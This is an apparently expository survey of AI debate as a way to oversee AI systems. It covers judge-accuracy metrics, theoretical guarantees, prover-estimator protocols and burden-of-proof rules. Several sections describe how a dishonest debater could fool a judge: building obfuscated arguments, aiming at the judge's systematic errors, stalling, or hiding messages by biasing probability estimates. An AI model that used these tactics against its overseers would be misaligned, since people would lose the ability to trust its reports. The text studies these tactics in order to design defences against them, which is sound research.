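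Even a suitable measure can give similar scores to very different changes in a judge's behavior. When Elasky and colleagues added the critic's opening stance to the bare answer, macro-F1 rose by 18.5 points with a pair of Qwen models and by 14 points with a pair of Claude Opus models. The Qwen judge improved because it accepted wrong answers less often (down 35 points), while it accepted correct ones about as often as before. The Opus judge had been too harsh, and it improved because it accepted correct answers more often (up 33 points), though it also accepted slightly more wrong ones. If the main concern is to avoid rewarding bad answers, the first change is much better.

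### Opposite shifts that cancel

An average over all judges can hide large effects if different judges move in opposite directions. Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about a topic before judging. This table shows their accuracy before and after:

| | Correct belief | Mistaken belief | All judges |
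|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 51.5% → 48% |
| **Debate** | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Consultancy made the judges who started with a correct belief 17 points less accurate and the others 10 points more accurate. Debate moved both groups further towards what they already believed. These opposite changes in accuracy mostly cancel in the last column, which shows the average. With equal groups, the average change is (−17 + 10)/2 = −3.5 points for consultancy, and it is −1.5 points for debate.

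The last column correctly gives the accuracy of such a mixed group of judges, but it doesn't show whether the arguments influenced anyone. It also depends on the half-and-half mix. If 90% of the judges had begun with the mistaken belief, the same shifts would make consultancy look helpful, with a gain of about 7 points.

### Does the protocol reward telling the truth?

All of these measures describe the judge. If the verdict is going to train a system, we also want to know whether that system would do better by arguing for the truth. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference for this purpose:

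ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. An easily persuaded judge could give 0.9 in both, and the agent would then gain nothing by being honest.

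Sudhir and colleagues show why accuracy is not enough by imagining a protocol in which the agent picks any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose correct answers to easy questions, so the judge would be very accurate. But p_true and p_false would both be 1, so the score difference would be 0. The accuracy would come entirely from the agent's existing honesty, which the protocol does nothing to preserve.

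In a simultaneous debate between two copies of the same model, the two conversations are identical because one copy argues for each answer in both. Then p_false = 1 − p_true, so the score difference contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the truth. In consultancy, the score difference contains more information than that confidence, which is one reason comparing the accuracy of debate and consultancy can mislead.

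For their own experiment, the researchers used a version without logarithms, which simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false) and has a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke at the same time. A judge who answered alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. On these questions, debate gave the agent only slightly more incentive to be honest than rewarding it for agreeing with the judge's own opinion would have, and consultancy gave it far less. The test was small, with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model. It also assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer does so about as well as a model that had learned to deceive.

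The two versions of the score can give different results for the same rule change. If a stricter burden of proof halved both probabilities, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.3, the logarithmic score would stay at 0.29 while the other would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. Neither version shows whether a rule works directly or by changing what the agents say, so the score can only supplement the designs above.

### What a study should report

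Before attributing verdicts to rules or to arguments, a study should report these comparisons:

- **The same transcripts under each rule**, to measure the direct effect.
- **Several new debates per question under each rule**, judged under both the old and the new instructions, to measure the effect through the arguments and any interaction.
- **Both reading orders where the speeches allow it**, with the number of verdicts that change in each direction and a repeat reading to measure noise.
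- **Each debater on both sides**, if the experimenters assign the answers.
- **The judge without a debate, and with a similar amount of one-sided text**, to measure what the opposing speaker adds.
- **Separate results for correct and incorrect answers, and for judges who began right and wrong**, so that opposite shifts remain visible.

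## What the rules settle when both debaters play perfectly

Real debaters miss good arguments, so the result of an experiment always depends on their skill as well as the rules. Theorists remove skill by asking who would win if both sides always made the best argument available. The winner then depends only on the rules, the facts and the judge, and we can ask whether the rules let the right side win.

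### A debate solved from the end

Irving and colleagues illustrate their method with a debate about where to go on holiday. In a simplified version, the only two destinations are Alaska and Bali. The judge prefers warm weather and leaves in a month. Bali requires a new passport, which an express service can supply in two weeks, so Bali is the right answer. The judge has forgotten about the passport and has never heard of the express service. Each statement makes one point that the judge can check, and whoever is ahead after the last statement wins.

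Suppose the rules allow four statements, starting with Alice's choice of destination. We can find the winner by starting at the last statement and working backwards, which game theorists call backward induction. Say Alice chooses Alaska, Bob replies that Bali is warmer, and Alice raises the passport problem. Bob then wins by using the last statement to mention the express service. If Alice instead used her second turn to praise Alaska's summers, the judge would still prefer Bali, so she loses either way. If Alice chooses Bali, Bob's best reply is the passport problem. She answers with the express service, and Bob has no true point left that would change the judge's mind. If Alice plays perfectly, she therefore chooses Bali, and we know before anyone speaks that she will win.

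The result changes if the debate is shorter:

| Alice's answer | Two statements | Three statements | Four statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alaska (wrong)** | Bob wins | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| **Bali (right)** | Bob wins | Alice wins | Alice wins |

With two statements, Bob wins whatever Alice answers, and with three, Alice wins whatever she answers, so neither rule gives her a reason to choose the right destination. With four, she wins only if her answer is right. A fifth statement would change nothing, because neither debater would have anything to add.

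The full reason Bali wins is the tree of all possible debates, which is far too large to show anyone when the question is hard. A single debate follows one path through that tree. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is still good evidence about the whole tree if strong debaters chose it. In the same way, a beginner can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by seeing who wins a game, without understanding the moves.

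### Why two advocates can settle more than one

To find out which questions debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues gave the debaters unlimited computing power and replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means the judge's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

A single advocate can convince such a judge of any claim that has a short, easily checked proof. Suppose Alice claims that 200 wedding guests can be seated at 25 tables without putting enemies together. She shows the judge a seating plan, and the judge checks it table by table. Complexity theorists use the name NP for the class of questions where this works.

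If Alice claims instead that her plan uses the fewest tables possible, the plan alone doesn't prove it. Bob can refute her by showing a plan with fewer tables. If he doesn't, the judge can conclude that Alice is right, because a perfect Bob would have found such a plan if one existed. The judge is now deciding whether there is a plan x such that, for every rival plan y, x is at least as good. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question. If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

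Counting prime numbers shows how the turns do this. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules make her divide her count between the two halves of the range, and let Bob pick which half to examine next:

1. Alice says there are 4 primes from 0 to 7 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob picks 8 to 15, where there are really 2.
2. Alice says there is 1 from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, where there is really 1.
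3. Alice says there is 1 from 12 to 13 and 1 from 14 to 15. Bob picks 14 to 15, where there are none.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob picks 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob. The judge had to add a few pairs of numbers and check whether one number was prime. Doubling the range adds only one round, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion numbers. Wherever Alice puts the extra prime, a wrong total means that at least one half has a wrong count, so Bob can keep picking a wrong half until one number remains. If the rules let Alice pick the half, she would pick 0 to 7, where her count is correct, and win with the same false total.

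A single advocate can also reach PSPACE if the judge may question her at length. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why this result from 1992 is of limited use for supervising AI. It requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, which we don't have for tasks that involve asking people for their judgement. The result for two debaters still holds for such tasks. Other researchers have proved that no single-advocate method can work for all of them. For example, if the outcome depends on every one of a thousand human judgements, a judge with only one advocate has to recheck all thousand.

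Chen and colleagues avoid this for robust tasks, whose outcome stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. If more than 5% of the judgements would have to change to alter the outcome, the judge must recheck on the order of 1/0.05 = 20 of them, however many the task involves. They consider this approach safer than debate, which assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

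### How little the judge has to read

Even a polynomial amount of reading may be too much for a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how many bits the judge has to inspect, which it calls debate query complexity. It starts with questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one.

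Alice writes down the value of every gate, including the last one, which gives the answer. Bob accepts this or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If the answer is wrong, there must be such a gate. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs log₂(s) bits to read which gate Bob named, and 3 more for that gate's value and its two inputs:

bits inspected ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. If Bob names an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1 as its output, the judge rules for Bob, because an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

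The method extends to everything debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, because the debaters can also argue about the judge's reasoning. Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points out a faulty step. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, so the number cannot be much lower.

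The debate saves time only for the judge. Alice still writes a million values so that the judge can read just 23 bits, and the proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. It is also hard to say how much human effort a bit represents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models scale in this way.

### Checking one step of a long task

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power for the honest debater. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest side and the judge can do their work at a reasonable cost, even against an opponent with unlimited resources. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and gives the debaters a plan for reviewing the published studies:

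1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step. Where the plan calls for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, she predicts what people would say.
2. Bob checks her steps. He can end the debate at any of them by challenging it.
3. The judge examines only the challenged step, asking people if it is a matter of judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

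If Bob challenges nothing, Alice's answer stands.

People often disagree, so Alice can give her predictions as probabilities. Suppose she excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of raters would call it flawed. If Bob challenges her estimate, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

The number of raters depends on how much small errors in the estimates could change the final result, not on the length of the task. The paper expresses this sensitivity as a number K. If no estimate is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. Even for K = 1, the published formulas require Alice's estimates to be accurate to within about a sixth of a percentage point, and they require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs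 are usually far larger than necessary, but this one would have to shrink enormously for the protocol to be usable as written.

The protocol also requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If it solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would list her own 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob picks, for a total of 2,000, but this works only if Bob knows which step to pick.

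### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs that the true answer wins assume that both debaters play optimally, that the judge answers the last small question correctly, and that the honest debater has enough resources to find the decisive point.

Debaters would have to learn optimal play through training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained model is honest. The argument requires honesty to be the best strategy for both debaters when each is playing its best response to the other. It also requires training to converge to that point, since a dishonest strategy might be rewarded until it does.

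Even when both debaters play perfectly, the truth can lose if the rules don't suit the question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers claims that are true only if several separate facts all hold. The honest debater has to reveal all of them, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any. If the honest debater runs out of turns before finishing, optimal play can favour a false answer. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a plausible problem that takes a long time to answer, until the judge loses patience.

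If the judge is wrong about the last question, the debater making a false claim can win. There are 31 primes below 128, but suppose Alice claims 32, and the judge believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13). Alice puts her extra prime at 91 and counts correctly everywhere else. Whichever false count Bob attacks, the debate ends at 91, and the judge rules for Alice. The judge's mistake would rarely matter if Alice placed the extra prime at random, but a perfect debater will look for such mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic errors of this kind as a weak point of debate.

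### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption about effort failed in debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number used in cryptography that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he could tell every time she divided a range, he could factor the number. Instead he has to guess, and after ten divisions the chance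 that he has always picked the range containing the factor is 1 in 1,024. This problem didn't arise in the prime-counting debate because we assumed that Bob could count the primes in any range.

The judge can't just take Bob's word for it. When Bob presents a proof that his test is reliable, Alice can say that one of its steps must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but can't find it. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is almost every step in Alice's.

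Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard but checking his proof is not. In the physics debates, they saw no comparable way to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart. They also describe how a debater can build a dishonest argument without knowing where it breaks down. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about equally likely to be true or false if their answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way.

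Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough for the debaters to search for errors, or so robust that it would take many errors to overturn it.

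In the RSA debate, Bob knows he has the right answer but loses because the rules require him to say where Alice went wrong, which he can't do. Doubly-efficient debate keeps that requirement, but Bob can meet it because he can check every step that Alice writes out.

### Prover-estimator debate

The other solution is to drop the requirement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She divides that subclaim the same way, and the process repeats until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

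If Alice said "too low" in the last round, her reward is the truth (1 or 0) minus Bob's probability. If she said "too high", her reward is Bob's probability minus the truth. In both cases, Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person judges it. Her expected reward is

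0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0

She gains nothing from an error she can't find herself. If all ten subclaims are true and Bob still gives each one 90%, she earns 0.1 every time, so he would do better to raise his estimates.

In earlier rounds, the rewards are smaller and depend on whether Bob's estimate for a claim is consistent with his estimates for its parts. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's opening estimate agrees with her answer. When Bob plays well, this is almost the only reward she can count on, so it is in her interest to answer correctly.

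For an honest Alice to win, the model has to be able to give the correct answer to every subclaim in her argument (provability), and small changes in the subclaims must not change the conclusion much (stability). Suppose she claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this as ρ = 4, where a higher ρ means a more fragile argument. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one wrong study is enough, and ρ is 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should distrust an argument this fragile anyway when every part of it depends on fuzzy human judgement.

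Bob can defeat false answers on average even when the argument is unstable. The protocol's typical mistake is therefore to reject a correct answer for which Alice has only unstable arguments. This is less harmful in training than accepting a false answer, but it could exclude a lot of good reasoning, such as long proofs in which every step is essential.

The guarantee has other limits. Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten. The proof also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob adapts to it. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the resulting error in the main theorem.

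*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler rule. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he shows that it is. This objection would defeat an argument that relies on 50 of 99 studies. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues there.

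If Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support her when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies she counts don't support her. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of these at random. If the argument has three levels like this, his chance of picking a false claim at every level is at least 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 293 times would catch Alice with 99% probability. With each claim divided into 99 subclaims, the full argument would have 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level.

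Under this rule, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that, for the same kind of argument, no protocol can do substantially better without assuming something about how human judgement works.

Prover-estimator debate drops the exchange of counterarguments that was central to the original proposal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether a protocol could restore this exchange and still prevent obfuscation.

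### A test with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to minimise the squared error of its probabilities and used reinforcement learning to train the prover. Stronger models judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

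Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover barely changed from the original model. The larger models did not clearly do better. In a sample debate after training, the 3-billion-parameter prover made subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

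Guan and Hou compare these results with the theory's assumptions. The estimates were inaccurate, the arguments were incoherent, the prover did not find its best response, and the rewards were too noisy to track correctness well. They conclude that incentives that work in equilibrium may be impossible to learn through ordinary training, and that the problem is not only a matter of scale.

The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. All three models were small by the standards of 2026, the debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. They also trained the estimator to be accurate rather than to beat the prover, which isn't quite the game the theorem describes. Since the prover hardly learned anything, we can't tell whether the rules would have rewarded it for honesty. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol.

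### What a correct verdict leaves open

Perfect debaters would still have a choice of winning arguments. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove the bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests poor maintenance, or using evidence that doesn't. Her choice might affect whom the judge blames, although the debate isn't about blame.

A debater can reveal some of this information without bad intent. Suppose Alice has to find one faulty record in a database, and one half contains three times as many faults as the other. If she searches at random and reports the first fault she finds, it will come from the worse half 75% of the time. Her answer is correct and her method is fair, but her answer also gives the judge evidence about which half is worse.

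In doubly-efficient debate, Alice can also deliberately send a message by shifting all her probability estimates slightly up for "yes" or down for "no". The information revealed per round grows with the square of the shift, so if she halves the shift, she needs four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount. Larger shifts need fewer rounds, but Bob can catch them and win.

Holland and colleagues propose a rule that lets Bob challenge either a single estimate or Alice's tendency to estimate too high or too low on average over a recent stretch of rounds. Because random errors tend to cancel over many rounds, a check over 100 rounds can detect a constant lean a tenth as large as a one-round check can. Under this rule, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who leans by more than a set amount wins less than 1% of the time. The rule requires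 more work from the judge and stops only a constant lean. If Alice raised and lowered her estimates in a pattern agreed in advance, the deviations would cancel and she could still send her message.

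## Burden of proof, default winners and unanswered claims

Real debates often end without a decisive argument, but the judge still has to name a winner. The protocol therefore needs default rules for who wins if neither side proves anything, if the critic makes no challenge, or if a claim goes unanswered. The best-known default is the burden of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution has this burden, so the defendant is acquitted if the prosecution proves nothing.

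How heavy the burden should be depends on which mistakes do more harm. Suppose the judge thinks Alice's answer is right with probability p, and accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The expected harm is c(1 − p) from accepting and p from rejecting, so the judge should accept only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If both mistakes are equally bad (c = 1), anything above 50% is enough. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad, Alice has to reach 75%.

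This calculation takes p as given, but debaters who know the rule will choose their arguments to suit it. Glazer and Rubinstein account for this in their model by looking for the rule that works best once both debaters exploit it.

### Five facts and two arguments

In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, Alice says that channel A has better programmes than channel B, and Bob says the reverse. An expert has written a report for each weekday, naming the better channel that day. Alice and Bob have read all five reports. The judge, whom Glazer and Rubinstein call the listener, has read none and wants to choose the channel that the expert preferred on more days.

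The five results together make up the state of the world. Each day is equally likely to favour either channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. Debaters can quote only reports that favour their own side, and they cannot lie about them. Glazer and Rubinstein specify in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that a debater who says nothing loses.

The judge has time for only two reports. With time for three, the judge could ask Alice for three reports in her favour and rule for her only if she had them, which would always give the right verdict. With two, some mistakes are unavoidable. The procedural rule settles who presents the reports, and the persuasion rule settles who wins for each combination the judge might hear. With the best persuasion rule for each procedure, the error rates are:

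| Procedure | Mistakes in 32 states | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presents two reports** | 4 | 12.5% |
| **Both present one simultaneously** | 5 | 15.6% |
| **Alice presents one, then Bob does** | 3 | 9.4% |

When Alice speaks alone, the simplest persuasion rule lets her win with any two favourable reports, but she then wins wrongly in all 10 states where exactly two days favour her. A better rule splits the days into two groups, Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires two favourable reports from the same group. If three or more days favour Alice, at least two of them fall in the same group, so she never loses unfairly. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) lists the four remaining mistakes, which are the states where exactly two days favour her and both fall in the same group.

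When both debaters speak at the same time, neither can choose a report that answers the other's. Under the best rule for this format, 10 of the states become guessing games in which the wrong side wins half the time, equivalent to five mistakes.

When Bob speaks second, the judge can use this rule:

| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| **Monday** | Tuesday |
| **Tuesday** | Wednesday or Friday |
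| **Wednesday** | Thursday |
| **Thursday** | Tuesday or Friday |
| **Friday** | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A was better on Monday, Thursday and Friday. If Alice quotes Monday, Bob answers with Tuesday and wins. She should quote Friday, because only Monday or Thursday would answer it, and both of those days favour her. If channel A was better only on Monday and Wednesday, Bob can answer whichever day she quotes, and he rightly wins.

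The rule gives the wrong verdict in three states. Alice wins when she should lose if only Monday and Tuesday favour her, or only Wednesday and Thursday. She loses when she should win if only Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour her.

### Why a reply's weight depends on what it answers

Although every report is equally good evidence and the days are independent, this rule makes sense because Bob's choice of reply is also evidence. Suppose Alice quotes Monday. If Bob had Tuesday's report, he would use it and win, so if he quotes Wednesday instead, the judge can conclude that Tuesday favours Alice. She then has two days to Bob's one, and she has a majority in three of the four possible combinations of the two unknown days.

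If Bob answers with Tuesday, the judge can also infer that Alice had no report that Bob couldn't answer, because she would have opened with it. Only five states fit her opening and his reply, and she deserves to win in one of them, so the probability that she is right is 20%. It is 75% after Bob's other reply, even though he quotes a single report in his favour in either case.

People seem to reason this way without having seen the model. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether they would answer Tuesday's report with Wednesday's or Thursday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's, the reply that wins under the table above. In another question, an opponent showed that education had got worse in Bangkok. Half of 38 students thought the best reply was evidence of improvement in Manila, and no more than 21% chose any one of Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. The students may have been mistaken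 about relevance, but under the model a preference for "nearby" replies can be rational.

In this model, which of two arguments wins can also depend on which is made first. According to the table, neither Monday nor Wednesday counts as an answer to the other, so Alice wins with whichever one she quotes first. Monday therefore defeats Wednesday when Alice opens with it, but not when Bob uses it as a reply. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has this kind of inconsistency.

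Such rules are hard to explain to a judge. If the rule can only distinguish early days (Monday to Wednesday) from late ones, the best sequential rule makes seven mistakes, while the one-speaker debate still makes four. The advantage of letting Bob reply therefore depends on a judge who can follow a complicated rule and debaters who know every fact and cannot lie.

### When unanswered claims stand

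Glazer and Rubinstein mention a much simpler rule that never produces a wrong verdict. Alice names three days that she says favour her, without proving it. Bob wins if he can produce a report showing that she is wrong about one of them, and otherwise Alice wins. The judge reads at most one report.

A claim stands unless the other side refutes it. This rule works here because Bob has read every report and cannot forge one. AI debaters may miss errors or invent them, so researchers discussing AI debate on web forums have struggled to say how the judge should treat an unanswered claim.

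Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked to add 3, 9, 4 and 7, and the judge has time to check only one addition of two numbers. Alice correctly answers 23, because 3 + 9 = 12 and 4 + 7 = 11. Bob then says that 4 + 7 is 10, and the debate ends. If the rules let unrefuted claims stand, Bob's objection stands and he wins. One more turn would let Alice refute him, but it would also let her win if she were the one lying, because under this rule whoever speaks last on a point wins it.

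The judge could instead weigh all the claims freely and choose the answer that seems more likely. Suppose Alice now answers 24 and gives no reasons. Bob answers 23 and sets out the three additions. The judge can check one of them but has to take Bob's word for the other two. If Alice usually gives the right answer, the judge may well believe her. She would gain little by explaining her answer, since each reason would give Bob something to attack.

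A judge who weighs claims freely may also fail to punish a debater caught in a falsehood. If Bob shows that one of Alice's additions is wrong, the judge might still think her answer more likely than his. This is a particular problem early in training, when both debaters make so many mistakes that catching one is weak evidence of whose answer is right.

### Three repairs

Debate rules can punish falsehoods by making a debater lose as soon as the judge catches them in one. If neither debater is caught, the judge chooses the winner freely. Bob would now beat Alice if she claimed that 3 + 9 is 13. But if she gives only her answer, "24", Bob needs three additions to refute her, and the judge can check only one. So under this rule, a debater with a false answer does better to give no reasons for it.

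A second repair makes the judge's trust depend on how much debate is left. If nobody challenges a claim with N + 1 turns remaining, the judge assumes its author could have defended it in a debate of N turns. When no turns remain, the judge makes a best guess. If someone challenges a claim, the rest of the debate is about that claim alone. A debater who gives reasons also beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the other side's reasons.

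Under these rules, Alice can no longer just say "24" and has to divide it, for example into 13 and 11. Bob challenges the 13, and the judge settles the debate by adding 3 and 9 to get 12. If Alice had truthfully said 12 and 11, and Bob had challenged the 11, the same kind of check would have shown that he was wrong. Speaking last no longer helps, because the judge can answer the last question without trusting either debater.

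The judge's assumption is wrong early in training, though, when Bob hasn't yet learned which claims to challenge. Even later, his silence shows only that he didn't expect a challenge to help him. He also has to know which half of the sum is wrong, and he wouldn't know that if the argument were obfuscated. It is unclear what the judge should conclude if two incompatible answers would both survive N turns.

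*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a third repair, in which the judge evaluates each claim on its merits instead of presuming it true until someone refutes it. The judge scores each reply as soon as a debater makes it, assuming that nobody will refute it later. If a reply seems to defeat the previous argument, the debater who made it earns 1 point and the other side loses 2. An unconvincing reply or a concession earns nothing. After each reply, the debate has some chance of ending.

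Suppose Alice correctly answers 23. Bob could concede and score 0. Instead he says that the two halves add up to 12 and 10, so the total is 22. The judge checks only that 12 + 10 = 22 and is convinced, so Bob gains 1 point and Alice loses 2. Alice then points out that 4 + 7 = 11, not 10. The judge checks this, and Alice gains 1 point while Bob loses 2. Bob concedes with a total of −1, so lying left him worse off than conceding at the start.

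He would have kept his point if the debate had ended before Alice could reply. If this happens with probability p, and Alice always refutes him otherwise, a successful lie is worth on average

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

With p = 0.1 this is −0.8, so he should concede. If he lost only 1 point when refuted, the lie would be worth 1 − (1 − p) = p, or +0.1, and he would do better to lie. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the reward, and the game can't be zero-sum.

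Alice also finishes on −1, although she told the truth throughout. If false replies often convince the judge, an honest debater may do better to concede early than to risk losing another 2 points. Roughly, a reply is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted. Debaters could also learn to challenge each other less, because one side no longer gains when the other loses.

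The proposal assumes that every bad argument has a refutation. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by lying if the other is honest, but there may also be dishonest equilibria. In a later note, the essay concedes that the judge cannot tell the two kinds of equilibrium apart if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply. The essay also concedes that it gives little reason to prefer the proposed scoring to a zero-sum game.

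### Defaults in current AI formats

In doubly-efficient debate, the critic, Bob, carries the burden of proof, because Alice's result stands if he never challenges a step. But in the version that Holland and colleagues set out, Alice can lose an unchallenged debate even when her claim is true. She claims that a random process, such as asking people who sometimes disagree, gives "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. If Bob stays silent, the judge adopts the result of the debate's own run of the process, which can be "no" up to a third of the time.

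Li and colleagues' rule against overly sensitive arguments puts a burden on Alice too, because she can lose under it even if everything she says is true.

The Google DeepMind experiment has no default of this kind. Kenton and colleagues instruct the judge to base the verdict only on whether Alice's original final answer is correct, even when she has no critic. In that case, Bob wins if Alice is wrong, although he doesn't appear in the transcript. When Alice has a second turn, the judge must also ignore who spoke last, so a rebuttal doesn't count for more because it went unanswered.

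These instructions do place one burden on Alice, since a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it counts as incorrect. The judge decides which results are too advanced to assume. Kenton and colleagues warn the judge that Alice might cite results that don't exist, and a weak judge would struggle to tell these from real ones. But the rule conflicts with the instruction to judge only the final answer. If Alice gets the right number by using a real theorem she hasn't proved, a judge who follows the rule will reject her solution, and the researchers' answer checker will count that verdict as a mistake.

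Elasky and colleagues assign the burden differently depending on the task. In their programming debates, the critic carries it, because the judge leans towards "correct" unless there is a concrete failing input. In their debates about ARC-AGI puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one, the proposer carries it. The judge has to work out the rule independently, check the proposed grid against it, and reject the answer if there is even one confirmed mismatch. A plausible explanation is not enough for the judge to accept the answer. Concessions don't count as evidence either, so the critic's agreement doesn't establish that an answer is correct.

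The programming rule protects working code from vague objections, but it also gives the benefit of the doubt to code that might be wrong. By the formula at the start of this section, that is the wrong default if accepting bad answers does more harm in training than rejecting good ones. The rule could still improve verdicts by offsetting a judge's tendency to reject too much.

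## Speaking order, assigned sides and prior commitment

A debate protocol must specify who speaks first, who chooses the answer each debater defends, and when the debaters must commit to their answers. Researchers have measured the effects of all three rules, but they have rarely managed to vary one without changing another.

### The second speaker's advantage

Suppose Alice and Bob have three turns each in a sequential debate, and Alice goes first. Bob can reply to all three of her speeches, but she can reply to only two of his, because his third ends the debate. In a simultaneous debate of the same length, each can reply only to the other's first two speeches.

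*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formats on 145 questions. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation if the patient's insurance won't cover it and the doctor must pay for the supplies. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment can measure how much a rule influences verdicts but not whether it makes them more accurate.

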